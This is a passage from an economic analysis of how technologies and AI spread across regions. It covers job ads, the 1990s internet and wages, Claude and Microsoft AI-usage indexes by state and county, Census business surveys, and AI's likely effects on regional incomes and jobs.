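For skilled work, matching the regional distribution of graduates is a more realistic end point than perfect evenness, which hardly anything in an economy reaches. Skilled work would match that distribution about 20 to 40 years sooner than it would become perfectly even.

The 54-year estimate could also be too short, because it assumes that concentration falls in a straight line. Kalyani and colleagues found little sign of a bend in the first 30 years, but technologies usually spread more slowly as they near their limit. If concentration instead fell each year by 1.85 per cent of what remained, the starting pace of the 54-year estimate, about 39 per cent of it would be left after 50 years.

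Job ads don't measure use, which is a bigger problem for anyone forecasting adoption. A shopkeeper who starts keeping accounts on a computer doesn't place an ad. Kalyani and colleagues point out that employers also stop mentioning a technology once everyone takes it for granted, as they have with electricity. The data also leave out the most rural counties, because each of the 917 areas is a city or town with its surroundings.

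The headline figure also mixes people who build a technology with people who use it. Kalyani and colleagues separated the two and found that the regional concentration of job ads for using a technology fell by about 3.6 per cent a year, a rate that would halve it in about 19 years. The concentration of ads for researching, developing and producing a technology fell by 1.4 per cent a year, which would halve it in about 50. The real difference is probably larger, because their method sorted only about two thirds of a test sample correctly, and such mistakes make the two groups look more alike.

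Jobs that use a technology reach most places late and slowly, as hybrid corn and electricity did, while jobs that create it may never reach most places. A national forecast that assumed a small city needs 50 years to start using new software would therefore be far too pessimistic, but 50 years might be too short for the best-paid technology jobs to spread.

### Business internet in the late 1990s

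Job ads can show where people work with a technology, but not whether it raised pay there. Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2012), in *The Internet and Local Wages*, studied pay directly, using the sudden arrival of the commercial internet in 1995. Many people expected the internet to help remote places most, because it made distance matter less.

Forman and colleagues counted a workplace as an advanced user if it had at least two demanding applications, such as online purchasing, customer service or software that runs a company's operations. They excluded email and web browsing, which almost every business had by 2000. Their data cover 86,879 private workplaces with more than 100 employees in 2,743 counties.

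Across all counties, average advanced use was associated with wage growth only about a quarter of a percentage point higher over five years, while overall wages rose by about 20 per cent. The large gains were in 163 counties (6 per cent of the total) that already had more than 150,000 people in 1990 and ranked in the top quarter for income, education and industries that rely on IT.

| | 163 leading counties | All other counties |
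|---|---|---|
| Wage growth, 1995–2000 | 28.6% | 20.5% |
| Part linked to advanced internet use | 6.5 points | 0.2 points |

The internet accounts for well over half of the 8.1-point difference in wage growth. Counties gained only when they had a large population, high incomes, many graduates and the right industries together.

Forman and colleagues found that counties that would later invest heavily in the internet were not pulling ahead between 1991 and 1995. The gap opened in 1996, just as businesses went online. This is good evidence that the heavy investors were not simply counties that were already booming before 1995. The researchers also predicted each county's investment from factors that should not affect wages directly, such as how many programmers its firms employed elsewhere, and got similar results in most versions of the analysis.

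The dot-com boom also happened in the late 1990s, however, and brought money into technology companies in many of the same counties. The test on earlier years can't separate the boom's effect from the internet's, because it covers a period before both. The result holds when Santa Clara and San Francisco are excluded, and the leading counties kept their gains from 1999 to 2005, which is some evidence against a bubble. The internet probably raised pay in these counties, but the size of the effect is less certain.

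Workers may not have kept all of the gain. Forman and colleagues did not subtract rent from wages, and higher pay in a crowded county can go to landlords through higher rents. They also could not tell whether skilled workers in general gained or only those in IT.

They found no link between advanced internet use and wages in the old industrial states around the Great Lakes, or in metropolitan counties where unemployment was above the median. Employers who need additional skilled workers don't have to raise pay when plenty are looking for jobs. A lagging region can therefore adopt the same technology as a leading one with little effect on its wages.

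The 163 leading counties had a large effect on the national figures, though, because 42 per cent of Americans lived there. Weighting the two groups by population gives a national gain of about 2.8 points, with more than nine tenths of it from the leading counties. Applying the leading counties' gain to the whole country would have given an estimate of 6.5 points, more than twice as high. Even a perfect count of who had the internet would not have corrected this error, which would have come from assuming that everyone who used it benefited equally.

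### Why expensive cities replaced clerks first

Computers also took jobs away, and did so fastest in rich cities. *IT investment and the earnings distribution* (American Economic Association, 2026) describes research by Jan Eeckhout, Christoph Hedtrich and Roberto Pinheiro, who studied IT spending at more than 200,000 workplaces in 2015. Firms in cities with expensive housing spent more on IT per worker, and those cities lost routine office jobs, such as bookkeeping and data entry, much faster. These jobs made up a larger share of work in expensive cities than in cheap ones in 1990, but a smaller share by 2015.

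A computer costs about the same everywhere, but clerks' wages vary by region. Suppose software that does a clerk's work costs $50,000 a year, and a clerk costs $60,000 in New York and $40,000 in a small town. The New York firm buys the software and the small-town firm keeps the clerk. If the software's price drops to $30,000, the small-town firm buys it too.

Eeckhout, Hedtrich and Pinheiro estimate that when IT becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to routine office workers, firms use about 2.5 per cent more of it per such worker. For scientists, engineers and similar staff the figure is only 0.87 per cent, which means that cheaper IT raises demand for them. The price of IT fell by 65 per cent between 1990 and 2015, which in their model explains about 30 per cent of the extra decline in routine office work in expensive cities.

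On this account, a low-wage region has a sensible reason to adopt late, as Griliches found with farmers on poor land, and its office workers keep their jobs for longer. Hedtrich expects AI to follow the same pattern, with the strongest adoption and effects in expensive cities. That is plausible if AI costs $50,000 a year, because whether a firm buys it would then depend on local wages. At $1,000 a year it would be cheaper than a clerk anywhere, and adoption would depend on other things, such as whether a firm knows how to use it.

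### The spread of AI patents in the United States and China

AI invention has so far followed the pattern that Kalyani and colleagues found, at least in the United States. In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to identify AI patents and found 876,668 in the United States from 1976 to 2023 and 651,630 in China from 2010 to 2023. American AI patenting stayed close to its early hubs, and a few large companies such as IBM, Microsoft, Google and Amazon dominated it. In China, it spread quickly from the pioneering cities to a growing number of secondary ones.

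One likely reason is that universities and state-owned companies play a much larger role in AI patenting in China than in the United States. Private Chinese firms cite these institutions' patents heavily, while American university patents are cited mostly by other universities. A technology can spread to more places in a country that has many inventing institutions outside its leading cities.

The Chinese and American records are not fully comparable. China's starts in 2010, when its AI patenting was still young and had more room to spread, while the American record includes decades after the hubs had formed. Major hubs also still dominate in both countries. Patents in secondary cities measure local invention, which may have little to do with how many local firms use AI. Still, the Chinese pattern suggests that the long dominance of pioneer locations in America is partly due to how the country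 organises research and is not inherent to new technologies.

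## AI use in American states and counties since 2025

AI invention has stayed close to its American hubs, but AI use could spread much faster than invention has, because anyone with a phone or computer and an internet connection can use a chatbot. Anthropic counts conversations with Claude in each state. Microsoft estimates the share of people in each county who use any of the major AI tools, and the Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI.

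### Claude use by state

Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) introduced the Anthropic AI Usage Index (AUI) in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. The index compares a place's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population, meaning people aged 15 to 64:

AUI = share of Claude use / share of working-age population

On this index, a state that uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population scores 1. A state with 2 per cent of the country's working-age people and 1 per cent of its Claude conversations scores 0.5. Because the index counts conversations rather than people, someone who opens Claude twenty times a day counts for far more than someone who uses it once a month.

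In August 2025 the District of Columbia scored 3.82 and Utah 3.78, well ahead of California at 2.13, New York at 1.58 and Virginia at 1.57. The bottom thirteen states scored between 0.21 and 0.42. They included Alabama, but also Iowa, which had led the country in adopting hybrid corn and farm telephones. Most states scored below 1, because California alone had a quarter of American use.

Richer states used Claude more, but income explained less than half of the variation between states. Anthropic (2026) reported in January that a state's mix of jobs mattered more. Use was higher in states with more workers in computing or in arts and media, and lower in states with more workers in transport. A 1 per cent higher share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs was associated with 0.36 per cent more use per person, and this share alone accounted for nearly two thirds of the variation.

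Those two figures are hard to reconcile. Taken literally, 0.36 per cent means a state with five times another's share of computing workers would use Claude only about 80 per cent more, yet the August index varied eighteenfold. Anthropic may have meant a rise of one percentage point, a much larger effect. A link between computing workers and Claude use is plausible either way, since about a third of conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, involved computing tasks.

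### How fast the states converged

Use became more even across states between August and November 2025, when the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, fell from 0.37 to 0.32. The coefficient is 0 when every state has the same use per person and approaches 1 when one state has nearly all of it. The fall means that the average difference between two states picked at random shrank from 74 to 64 per cent of the mean index. If the coefficient kept falling by 0.05 a quarter, it would reach zero in less than two years.

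Anthropic also fitted a model in which every state moves towards an index of 1 and closes the same fraction of its remaining gap each quarter:

ln AUI(t) = α + β ln AUI(t−1)

Here t counts quarters. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so ln AUI measures how far a state is from proportionate use. The constant α should be zero if every state's AUI is converging to 1, and β is the fraction of the gap that remains after one quarter. After n quarters the remaining fraction is βⁿ, so the gap halves after ln 0.5 / ln β quarters.

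The half-life is 2.65 quarters, or about 8 months, with β at 0.77, and 69 quarters, or about 17 years, with β at 0.99. Anthropic chose 0.99 to represent the pace at which important technologies spread in the twentieth century. The table applies the model to a state that starts at 0.30, within the range of the bottom thirteen states.

| β per quarter | Where it comes from | Gap halves in | 90% of gap closes in | Index after one year | Index after five years |
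|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | Simple regression | 8 months | 2.2 years | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 0.86 | Allowing for noise, weighted by population | 14 months | 3.8 years | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| 0.89 | Allowing for noise, unweighted | 18 months | 4.9 years | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | Twentieth-century benchmark | 17 years | 57 years | 0.31 | 0.37 |

From these estimates, Anthropic concluded that states could reach equal use in 2 to 5 years, about ten times as fast as earlier technologies spread. It said it could not rule out a much slower pace from three months of data.

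Convergence then slowed. In March 2026 Anthropic (2026) added data from February and lengthened its estimate to 5 to 9 years. If the estimate still refers to closing 90 per cent of the gap, β is between about 0.89 and 0.94. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a set of notes on the March report, gives the Gini coefficient as 0.37 in August, 0.31 in November and 0.29 in February. Anthropic published a slightly different November figure in January, but with either figure the second fall was smaller than the first.

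The five leading states' share of per-person use fell from 30 to 24 per cent over the six months. If all states were equal, it would be 10 per cent. The District of Columbia and Utah accounted for about 18 of the original 30 points, so much of the decline could have come from those two moving closer to the rest, with little catching up by the states that use AI least.

The latest estimate for states in the series is from February 2026. Anthropic published another report using data from spring 2026, but it had changed how it sampled conversations and did not update the state estimate.

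### Why equal use may take longer

Measurement error makes convergence look faster than it is. If a few heavy users in a small state happen to be busy during the week Anthropic samples in August, the state's index will be too high that week and drop back in November, which looks like convergence although people's usual use has not changed. Even with no real convergence between states, the regression would give a β of 0.77 if such one-off differences made up 23 per cent of the variation in the August figures.

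Random sampling error is probably much smaller than that. A state with 100 conversations in the sample has an error of about 10 per cent, while states commonly differed by a factor of two or more. The timing of the samples is a more likely source. Each covered a single week, and August falls in the school holidays, while coursework made up 19 per cent of conversations worldwide in mid-November. The return of coursework could raise use in states with many students relative to states with many programmers.

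Anthropic tried to remove the noise by replacing each state's August index with a prediction based on its mix of occupations, which a busy week in August cannot change. This raised the estimate of β to 0.89, or 0.86 with states weighted by population. The weighted estimate is too imprecise to rule out a β of 1, which would mean no convergence.

According to the corrected estimates, 11 to 14 per cent of the advantage that comes with a favourable mix of jobs disappeared in three months. The estimates can't show whether the rest will disappear too.

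That matters because the model assumes every state converges to the same level of use. States might instead settle at different levels because they have different jobs. If α differs between states, each settles where ln AUI = α / (1 − β). With β at 0.77, a state whose α is −0.12 settles at 0.59 instead of 1. Starting from 0.30, it would reach 0.35 after one quarter, compared with 0.40 for a state converging to 1. These two paths are hard to tell apart with a few quarters of noisy data, although the first state ends up with about 40 per cent less use.

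Anthropic's finding about computing workers makes it quite likely that states will settle at different levels of AI use, since Alabama will not acquire Virginia's mix of jobs in five years. The slowdown in convergence also fits this explanation. If all states were heading for 1 at a constant β, the estimated time to parity should have shortened as the months passed, but it doubled. However, noise may have made the first estimate too fast, and two intervals are too few to tell.

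Claude's users are also an unusual group. Only 12 per cent of respondents to Anthropic's 2026 survey of users were women. About 30 per cent worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4 per cent of American workers, so the index partly reflects where programmers live.

Anthropic reports that coding was also moving from Claude's chat service to its programming interface, which other software, including Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, uses to reach the model. The state figures published in 2025 cover only the chat service. If programmers in Seattle and Washington moved their work to Claude Code, the index there would fall and every other state's would rise, even if nobody elsewhere used Claude more.

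The claim's comparison with the twentieth century is its weakest part, because it relies on Kalyani and colleagues' 50-year figure, which describes job advertisements. Chatting with Claude is more like going online from home. Rural households had almost caught up in home internet use by 2000, about five years after the commercial internet arrived, so 5 to 9 years is not fast by comparison.

### How Microsoft estimates use in a county

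State averages combine big cities with remote farm counties. *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) contains Microsoft's first estimates of AI use for every American county. Its measure, AI User Share, is the estimated percentage of people aged 15 to 64 who use AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft's own Copilot.

The raw data are anonymous usage records, mostly from desktop and laptop computers. Misra and colleagues kept users with at least 90 minutes of activity in a month, identified each user's county from the computer's internet address, and calculated the share in each county who used an AI service. The raw share is reliable in large counties but would mean little in Harding County, New Mexico, which has 635 residents.

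They therefore used a statistical model that draws on other places when a county has little data:

ln(μ / (1 − μ)) = national baseline + age mix and county type + state effect + neighbouring counties + noise

Here μ is the share of users in the county, and the left-hand side keeps the estimate between 0 and 100 per cent. County type is metropolitan, micropolitan or rural. The more data a county has, the closer its estimate stays to its own records. Harding County's estimate comes almost entirely from its neighbours, its age mix and its rural status.

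Misra and colleagues then adjusted the results in several steps:

- They replaced the estimates for 268 of the 3,143 counties, mostly small ones with unreliable data, with a simpler estimate from age mix and state.
- They scaled each county for how many people have computers, smartphones and broadband, because the records miss people without a computer and most use on phones.
- They multiplied every county by the same factor so that the national average matched Microsoft's national estimate, which was 31.3 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026).

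### The rural gap and the college towns

AI User Share was 32.9 per cent in metropolitan counties, 21.8 per cent in micropolitan ones and 16.2 per cent in rural ones. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* calls this a significant divide.

Microsoft's rural group is much smaller than the fifth of Americans who count as rural in the broadband figures. It contains only counties that are completely rural or have fewer than 5,000 people living in towns. The rural average is 16.7 points below the metropolitan average, but the national average is only 1.6 points below it, so these counties can hold at most about a tenth of working-age people, even if nobody lived in micropolitan counties.

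College towns had the highest AI use. Williamsburg, Virginia, home of the College of William & Mary, came first at 73.7 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026) gives 67.5 per cent for Harrisonburg, Virginia. All of the top 15 counties with at least 10,000 working-age residents have a college or university. The figures may be imprecise because the records locate people by internet address, so a student who lives across the county line may be counted in the town where the campus is.

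The gaps inside a state can be far wider than the gaps between states. *How AI is fueling digital divide* (Joslyn, 2026) reports AI use of 57.2 per cent in Douglas County, Kansas, the eighth highest in the country, and well below 15 per cent in the state's ten lowest counties, all of them rural. Remote counties are not always far behind. Ellis County, which is in the thinly populated west of the state and has a university, reached 31.4 per cent, almost exactly the national average.

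Microsoft's and Anthropic's data rank the states differently. Route Fifty lists Microsoft's top five as Maryland (36.3 per cent), Utah (35.7), Texas (35.3), Virginia (34.7) and New Jersey (34.5). Texas ranks above California in Microsoft's data, but in Anthropic's August data Texas scored below 0.9 and California above 2. California has many heavy Claude users, while Texas has many people who use some AI tool. Forecasts of how many people will use AI should rely on Microsoft's ranking, and Anthropic's may be a better guide to intensive technical use.

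### How much of the rural gap comes from the model

The county estimates use urbanicity as an input, so using them to measure the rural gap is partly circular. Suppose a rural county's type, age mix and neighbours predict AI use of 16 per cent, while the few computers observed there suggest 30. If the county's own data get a tenth of the weight, the estimate is about 17 per cent. A rural county that had adopted AI unusually quickly would therefore look much like the counties around it in the estimates.

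Misra and colleagues estimated the size of the gap from counties with enough data rather than assuming it, so there is real evidence behind it. It is unclear whether small rural counties resemble the larger rural counties used to fit the model.

Their tests can't be used to settle this. They refitted the model 51 times, each time leaving out one state and predicting its counties from national patterns alone. The predictions came within 2 percentage points of the full model's estimates on average, with a correlation of 0.88. But the test covered only the 1,602 counties with more than 10,000 regular users, about half of all counties, and it compared the model with itself because no independent county data on AI use exist. The close match also shows that age and county type can produce much of the final map without any local information.

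Broadband raises a similar problem because Microsoft lowers its estimates for counties where fewer people have broadband. The correction is sensible, since the records include only people who are online. But any link found between poor broadband and low AI use would then partly reflect the adjustment, so the estimates are a poor basis for predicting how better broadband would affect AI use.

Some other evidence points to a real urban-rural gap. AI use is higher in counties with more professional services, finance, information and health care, and lower in those with more manufacturing, farming, construction and mining, even after controlling for county type, age and income. Rural counties have more of the second group of industries and fewer young adults. Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines* (2026) attributes part of the split to trust in AI, and Misra and colleagues cite surveys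 that found differences in trust between urban and rural communities. The true gap is therefore probably large, though "16.2" is misleadingly precise.

### Two years behind or half as high

A single set of county estimates can't show whether rural areas started late or will stop at a lower level. Microsoft's estimate of the national share of people using AI rose from about 28 per cent at the end of 2025 to 33.0 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent, that is a speed of about 0.47 a year, close to Alabama's speed with hybrid corn. At that speed, rural counties are about two years behind metropolitan ones, and the delay is nearly the same with a ceiling of 60 per cent.

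But a rural ceiling half as high as the metropolitan one fits just as well. Rural counties could have started on the same day and moved at the same speed, and they would still show 16 per cent today. The two explanations lead to very different places:

| | Metropolitan | Rural, if two years late | Rural, if the ceiling is half as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 33% | 16% | 16% |
| One year later | 44% | 24% | 22% |
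| Two years later | 56% | 33% | 27% |
| Eventually | 100% | 100% | 49% |

After one year the two rural forecasts differ by only 2 points, no more than the average error in Microsoft's test on single counties. A second round of county estimates in 2027 would probably not show which forecast is more accurate, but a third might. The speed of growth is also uncertain. The national share rose by 3 points in the first quarter of 2026 and by 1.7 in the second, and slower growth would mean a longer delay.

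### Businesses in the Census survey

In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the Census Bureau asks a large sample of employers every two weeks whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Fortune (2024) reported in early 2024 that the share using AI had risen from 3.7 to 5.4 per cent within a few months. The share was about 10 per cent in late 2025 and 20 per cent in early 2026.

Most of that last doubling came from a change in the survey question. Until November 2025 the survey asked about AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about AI in any business function, including tasks such as drafting emails. Under the new wording the share stayed between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Forecasts that join the two series would overstate the growth in adoption.

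Differences between states are small in this survey. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026) reports business AI use of about 20 per cent in Minnesota and an average of about 18 per cent across Minnesota, Montana and the two Dakotas, which implies about 17 per cent for the other three. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using AI* (Smith, 2026) reports that 18.9 per cent of businesses in North Carolina used AI and 22.4 per cent planned to within six months.

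In *The Emerging AI 'Révolution Tranquille' in America*, Malik (2025) identified fourteen states as persistently low in both firms' use of AI and their plans to use it, including Montana, the Dakotas, Mississippi, Arkansas, Maine and Iowa. Malik used data from September 2023 to April 2025, when only about 4 to 7 per cent of firms nationally used AI, and cautioned that the differences between states were too small to mean much. Poleg's *Business AI use by state*, which maps the survey up to August 2026, also warns that missing data and sampling error limit comparisons between individual states.

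Business AI use in the northern plains is only about 3 percentage points below the national rate, although Microsoft estimates that rural use is half the metropolitan level. This is partly because state averages include cities, such as Fargo in North Dakota. The survey also counts a firm the same way whether one employee uses a chatbot or all of them do, so it is a poor measure of how intensively firms use AI.

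AI use varies more by industry and firm size than by state. In early May 2026, 39.7 per cent of businesses in the information sector used AI, compared with about 14 per cent in retail. Garcia Luna reports under 10 per cent in farming, construction, transport, and hotels and restaurants. The share was 37 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees and under 20 per cent among those with four or fewer.

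Differences in AI use between industries could produce a regional gap by themselves. If 40 per cent of firms in information and professional services use AI, and 10 per cent of other firms do, a city with half its firms in the first group would have 25 per cent of its firms using AI. A rural county with a tenth of its firms in that group would have 13 per cent, even though adoption rates within each group are the same in both places.

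Firms with no plans to use AI most often said that it did not apply to their work. About a fifth had concerns about safety, and a similar share said they knew too little about what AI could do. Some firms that said AI did not apply may have judged correctly, like a farmer who saw no point in buying hybrid seed for poor land. Others may be like a builder who has never seen AI write an estimate or check an invoice, and better information would change their answer.

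### Does experience preserve an early lead?

Regions that start early also have more experienced users. In the March report, Anthropic used Claude to judge whether each conversation had succeeded. The success rate for people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier was about 5 percentage points higher than newer users' rate, or 10 per cent higher in relative terms.

Experienced users might bring easier or better-suited tasks. When Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, such as valuing a company, the difference fell to about 3 points. It was about 4 points after also accounting for the AI model, the purpose of the conversation and the user's country.

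Anthropic suggests that people learn by using Claude and that early adoption may therefore reinforce itself. It also says its earliest users were probably more technical to begin with, and that people who gave up on Claude are missing from the data. Suppose half of new users succeed 70 per cent of the time and the other half 50 per cent, an average of 60. If everyone in the less successful half quits within six months, the remaining users average 70 per cent, although nobody has learned anything. Controlling for task can't remove this effect, so 4 points is probably too high an estimate of what people learn.

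Even if learning explains the whole gap in success between experienced and newer users, the effect on regions is small. If 60 per cent of users in a leading state are experienced, and 30 per cent in a lagging one, average success differs by 1.2 points, which is minor next to a twofold difference in how many people use AI. The difference in success would also shrink as newer users gained experience, unless people keep improving for years. One hint that they might is that the complexity of users' requests, measured in years of schooling, rises by almost one year for each year since they signed up, though the same selection effect could explain that too.

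People also take their experience with AI with them when they move. A student who learns to use AI in Williamsburg and then takes a job in Washington brings that skill to a city that already leads in AI use, so high use in college towns may benefit the places where graduates settle more than the towns themselves.

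## Which regions stand to gain or lose from AI

Researchers disagree about whether AI will widen or narrow income gaps between regions. Some predict that leading cities will adopt AI first and use it most, so their firms and workers will collect most of the gains. Anthropic warned in 2025 that if productivity rises more where people use AI more, the benefits may concentrate in regions that are already rich. The OECD (2024) expects generative AI, which produces text, code and images, to widen income gaps between urban and rural areas. Others predict that the gaps will narrow because AI will mainly replace office work, which is concentrated in cities.

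Poorer American regions have been catching up with richer ones much more slowly since about 1980, and either effect would come on top of that slowdown.

### Where the exposed work is

Exposure is the share of an area's or occupation's work tasks that AI could perform or speed up. *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts will likely differ*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, maps exposure for American counties. It combines the number of local workers in each occupation with OpenAI's ratings of how much AI could help with that occupation's tasks.

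In San Jose, 43 per cent of workers could see generative AI change at least half of their tasks, compared with 31 per cent in Las Vegas. The average is 35 per cent in metropolitan areas and 30 per cent elsewhere. By contrast, robots and earlier business software disrupted small towns and less educated areas the most.

Microsoft estimates that people in rural counties are about half as likely to use AI as people in metropolitan ones. The small gap in exposure, 35 percent versus 30 percent, could account for only a little of that difference.

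Researchers also disagree about whether exposure is good or bad for a place. Brookings expects the least exposed regions to avoid the worst job losses but miss the biggest gains. AEI's *AI and American Dynamism* says the map allows at least two somewhat contradictory conclusions. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) treats low exposure as a disadvantage, calling the clusters of low-exposure neighbourhoods on the city's edge a "spatial poverty trap".

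Exposure measures how much work AI could affect, not whether workers would earn more or less as a result. In a hypothetical example, AI affects 12 per cent of the work in a city and 5 per cent in a rural county, roughly the shares obtained by multiplying Brookings's exposure figures by Microsoft's usage figures. Rural income starts at 90 per cent of urban income, about its level in 2023.

| | City income | Rural income | Rural as share of city |
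|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| AI raises income from affected work by 30% | 103.6 | 91.4 | 88% |
| AI lowers income from affected work by 30% | 96.4 | 88.7 | 92% |

In both predictions AI affects cities more, but they differ on whether it will raise or lower incomes. The income gap narrows in the last row only because both places get poorer and the city loses more.

*Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, from the Digital Planet research group at Tufts University, projects something close to that last row. It estimates that AI will put 9.3 million American jobs at risk within two to five years, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 19.5 million. The District of Columbia has the highest share of jobs at risk, at 11.3 per cent, and Wyoming, Mississippi and Louisiana have the lowest. But the index leaves out new jobs and every other economic benefit of AI, so it can only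 show losses, and these will tend to be largest where the most exposed jobs are.

History gives some reason to doubt that job losses in cities will narrow the regional pay gap. Computers replaced clerks fastest in expensive cities, yet pay in dense cities still grew faster than elsewhere. AI could have a different effect because it can also do the work of analysts and programmers, whose rising pay did much to widen the gap.

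### Who could cope with losing a job

Measures of exposure also leave out how easily people could find other work. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, scored occupations on their workers' savings, age, how well their skills transfer to growing jobs, and the population density of their areas. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of jobs, 26.5 million were in occupations that scored above the median. These include many lawyers, software developers and financial managers.

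Another 6.1 million workers are highly exposed and have a score in the bottom quarter. Most do clerical and administrative work, and 86 per cent are women. They make up between 2.4 and 6.9 per cent of employment across metropolitan areas, with the highest shares in smaller places, especially college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois. Microsoft estimates that college towns also lead the country in AI use. A university can therefore bring a town both students who use AI heavily and a large number of secretaries whose jobs are at risk.

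The index gives an occupation the same score everywhere, though a clerk in Chicago has far more offices to apply to than a clerk in Laramie. It therefore probably understates the disadvantage of small places. Manning and colleagues add that their evidence comes mostly from local layoffs. Transferable skills would help less if AI reduced demand for many related jobs at once.

### Readiness to build AI and readiness to use it

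Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (2025) supports the prediction of a widening gap. It scores 195 metropolitan areas on 14 measures of talent, innovation and adoption, and sorts them into six groups:

| Group | Metropolitan areas | Typical position |
|---|---|---|
| Superstars | 2 (San Francisco and San Jose) | Far ahead on all three |
| Star Hubs | 28 | Strong on all three |
| Emerging Centers | 14 | Strong on two |
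| Focused Movers | 29 | Strong on one |
| Nascent Adopters | 79 | Moderate on all three |
| Others | 43 | Behind on several |

The San Francisco Bay Area has 13 per cent of US AI-related job postings. Thirty metropolitan areas have two thirds of them, according to Brookings' *AI seems everywhere, but regional readiness is uneven*, which argues that early leads in a technology tend to become permanent.

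Talent and innovation mostly measure a region's ability to build AI. The Nascent Adopters lag on both but still show notable adoption. A firm in Mississippi can buy the same AI system as a firm in San Francisco, whereas Southern farmers had to wait for breeders to develop hybrid corn suited to their soil and climate. Low readiness is therefore good evidence that a region will have few AI companies, but weaker evidence that its other companies will use little AI.

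### Invention, exposure and use in European regions

*The geography of artificial intelligence in European regions* (Buarque, Casas and colleagues, 2026) compares the European Union's regions on six indicators.

| | Indicator | How it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Number of AI patents, from more than 27,000 inventions | A few rich regions dominate |
| Invention | How closely AI connects to a region's other technologies | A few rich regions dominate |
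| Exposure | How well jobs match the tasks on which researchers test AI | Widespread |
| Exposure | How well jobs match expected near-term uses of AI | Widespread |
| Use | Workers' own reports of using AI | Widespread |
| Use | Firms' adoption, from official surveys | Rich regions lead |

Richer regions score higher on all six measures. Education is strongly linked to exposure but less strongly to patents and firms' adoption, so a well-educated workforce does not seem to be enough for either. Buarque and colleagues conclude that many workers use AI before their employers have any plan for it. They call the difference between exposure and productive use an "implementation gap" and attribute it to institutions, how firms organise work, and a lack of skills and other capabilities.

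This distinction matters for incomes because an accountant who drafts emails with a chatbot saves some time, but the firm gains much more if it reorganises its bookkeeping around AI. If only firms in rich regions do this, equal use by workers will not produce equal gains. However, the study shows correlations and can't establish causes, and its patent data end in 2019. A worker who tries AI occasionally may also count the same as one who relies on it.

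Part of Europe's regional gap in AI use is between countries. *AI diffusion in the EU* (Salas Fumás, 2026) reports that about 20 per cent of EU firms used AI in 2025, but more than 35 per cent did in Scandinavia and under 10 per cent in parts of the south and east. American states differ by only a few percentage points in the Census Bureau's business survey. Income, research spending and the use of digital tools at work explain some of the European gap, and Salas Fumás suggests that management and the quality of institutions may explain the rest. Lagging regions can learn from early adopters, but AI keeps changing, so they may still be learning one version when the leaders move to the next.

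Forecasts for Europe mostly point to wider gaps between regions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Regional Disparities*, Casas, Christou and colleagues use a preliminary model of EU regions to simulate the spread of AI, and find that conditions for workers improve in more developed regions but worsen or barely change in less developed ones. Guarascio, Reljic and Stöllinger (2025) similarly expect that regions with strong innovation systems may gain jobs.

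### American commuting zones, 2010–2021

Few studies have measured what happened to jobs and pay where firms adopted AI. Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, compared 722 American commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a labour market. Good data on AI adoption in each zone did not exist, so she estimated it from the local mix of industries:

zone's AI adoption = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × share of US firms in that industry using AI)

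The adoption rates come from a 2021 survey and are averages across five technologies, including machine learning, voice recognition and self-driving warehouse vehicles. The highest rate, in data processing, was only 6 per cent. If a tenth of a zone's jobs were in data processing and the rest in industries with 1 per cent adoption, its estimated adoption would be 1.5 per cent.

A simple comparison of zones could mislead, because firms in a booming area may both hire more people and buy more AI. Huang therefore predicted each zone's AI adoption from its 1990 industries and from how much European firms in those industries used AI. A local American boom in the 2010s could hardly have changed either. She also controlled for industrial robots, competition from Chinese imports, and each zone's starting population and industries.

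Huang found that employment fell more where estimated AI adoption was higher. In zones at the 75th percentile of adoption, the share of working-age people with jobs fell by 1.25 percentage points more than in zones at the 25th percentile. Average pay fell by about 3 per cent more, though this estimate is less precise. Manufacturing and low-skill services lost the most, as did middle-skill workers, men, people under 26 and people over 45.

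San Francisco, Seattle, New York and Boston all had high adoption, so the result gives some support to the prediction that the gap will narrow. It does not mean that these cities fell behind overall, because Huang's controls remove advantages such as those of having many graduates.

The finding holds when Huang ends the period in 2019, before the pandemic, or leaves out the 1 per cent of zones with the highest adoption. Zones that later had high adoption were not already losing jobs unusually fast between 1980 and 2010.

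The size of the effect is harder to believe. Huang's estimate implies that one more adopting firm per thousand was associated with about 7.5 fewer employed people per thousand of working age. That is a very large effect for so little AI, even though adopters tend to be large and averaging five technologies understates how many firms use at least one of them. The same industries probably also bought other labour-saving software, and the estimate may include its effects.

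*Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (2023) reports the opposite pattern in Europe, with employment doing better between 2011 and 2018 in regions with more workers in exposed occupations. Its measure counts jobs that AI could affect, while Huang's counts industries where firms had adopted AI, so the two may identify different regions as exposed.

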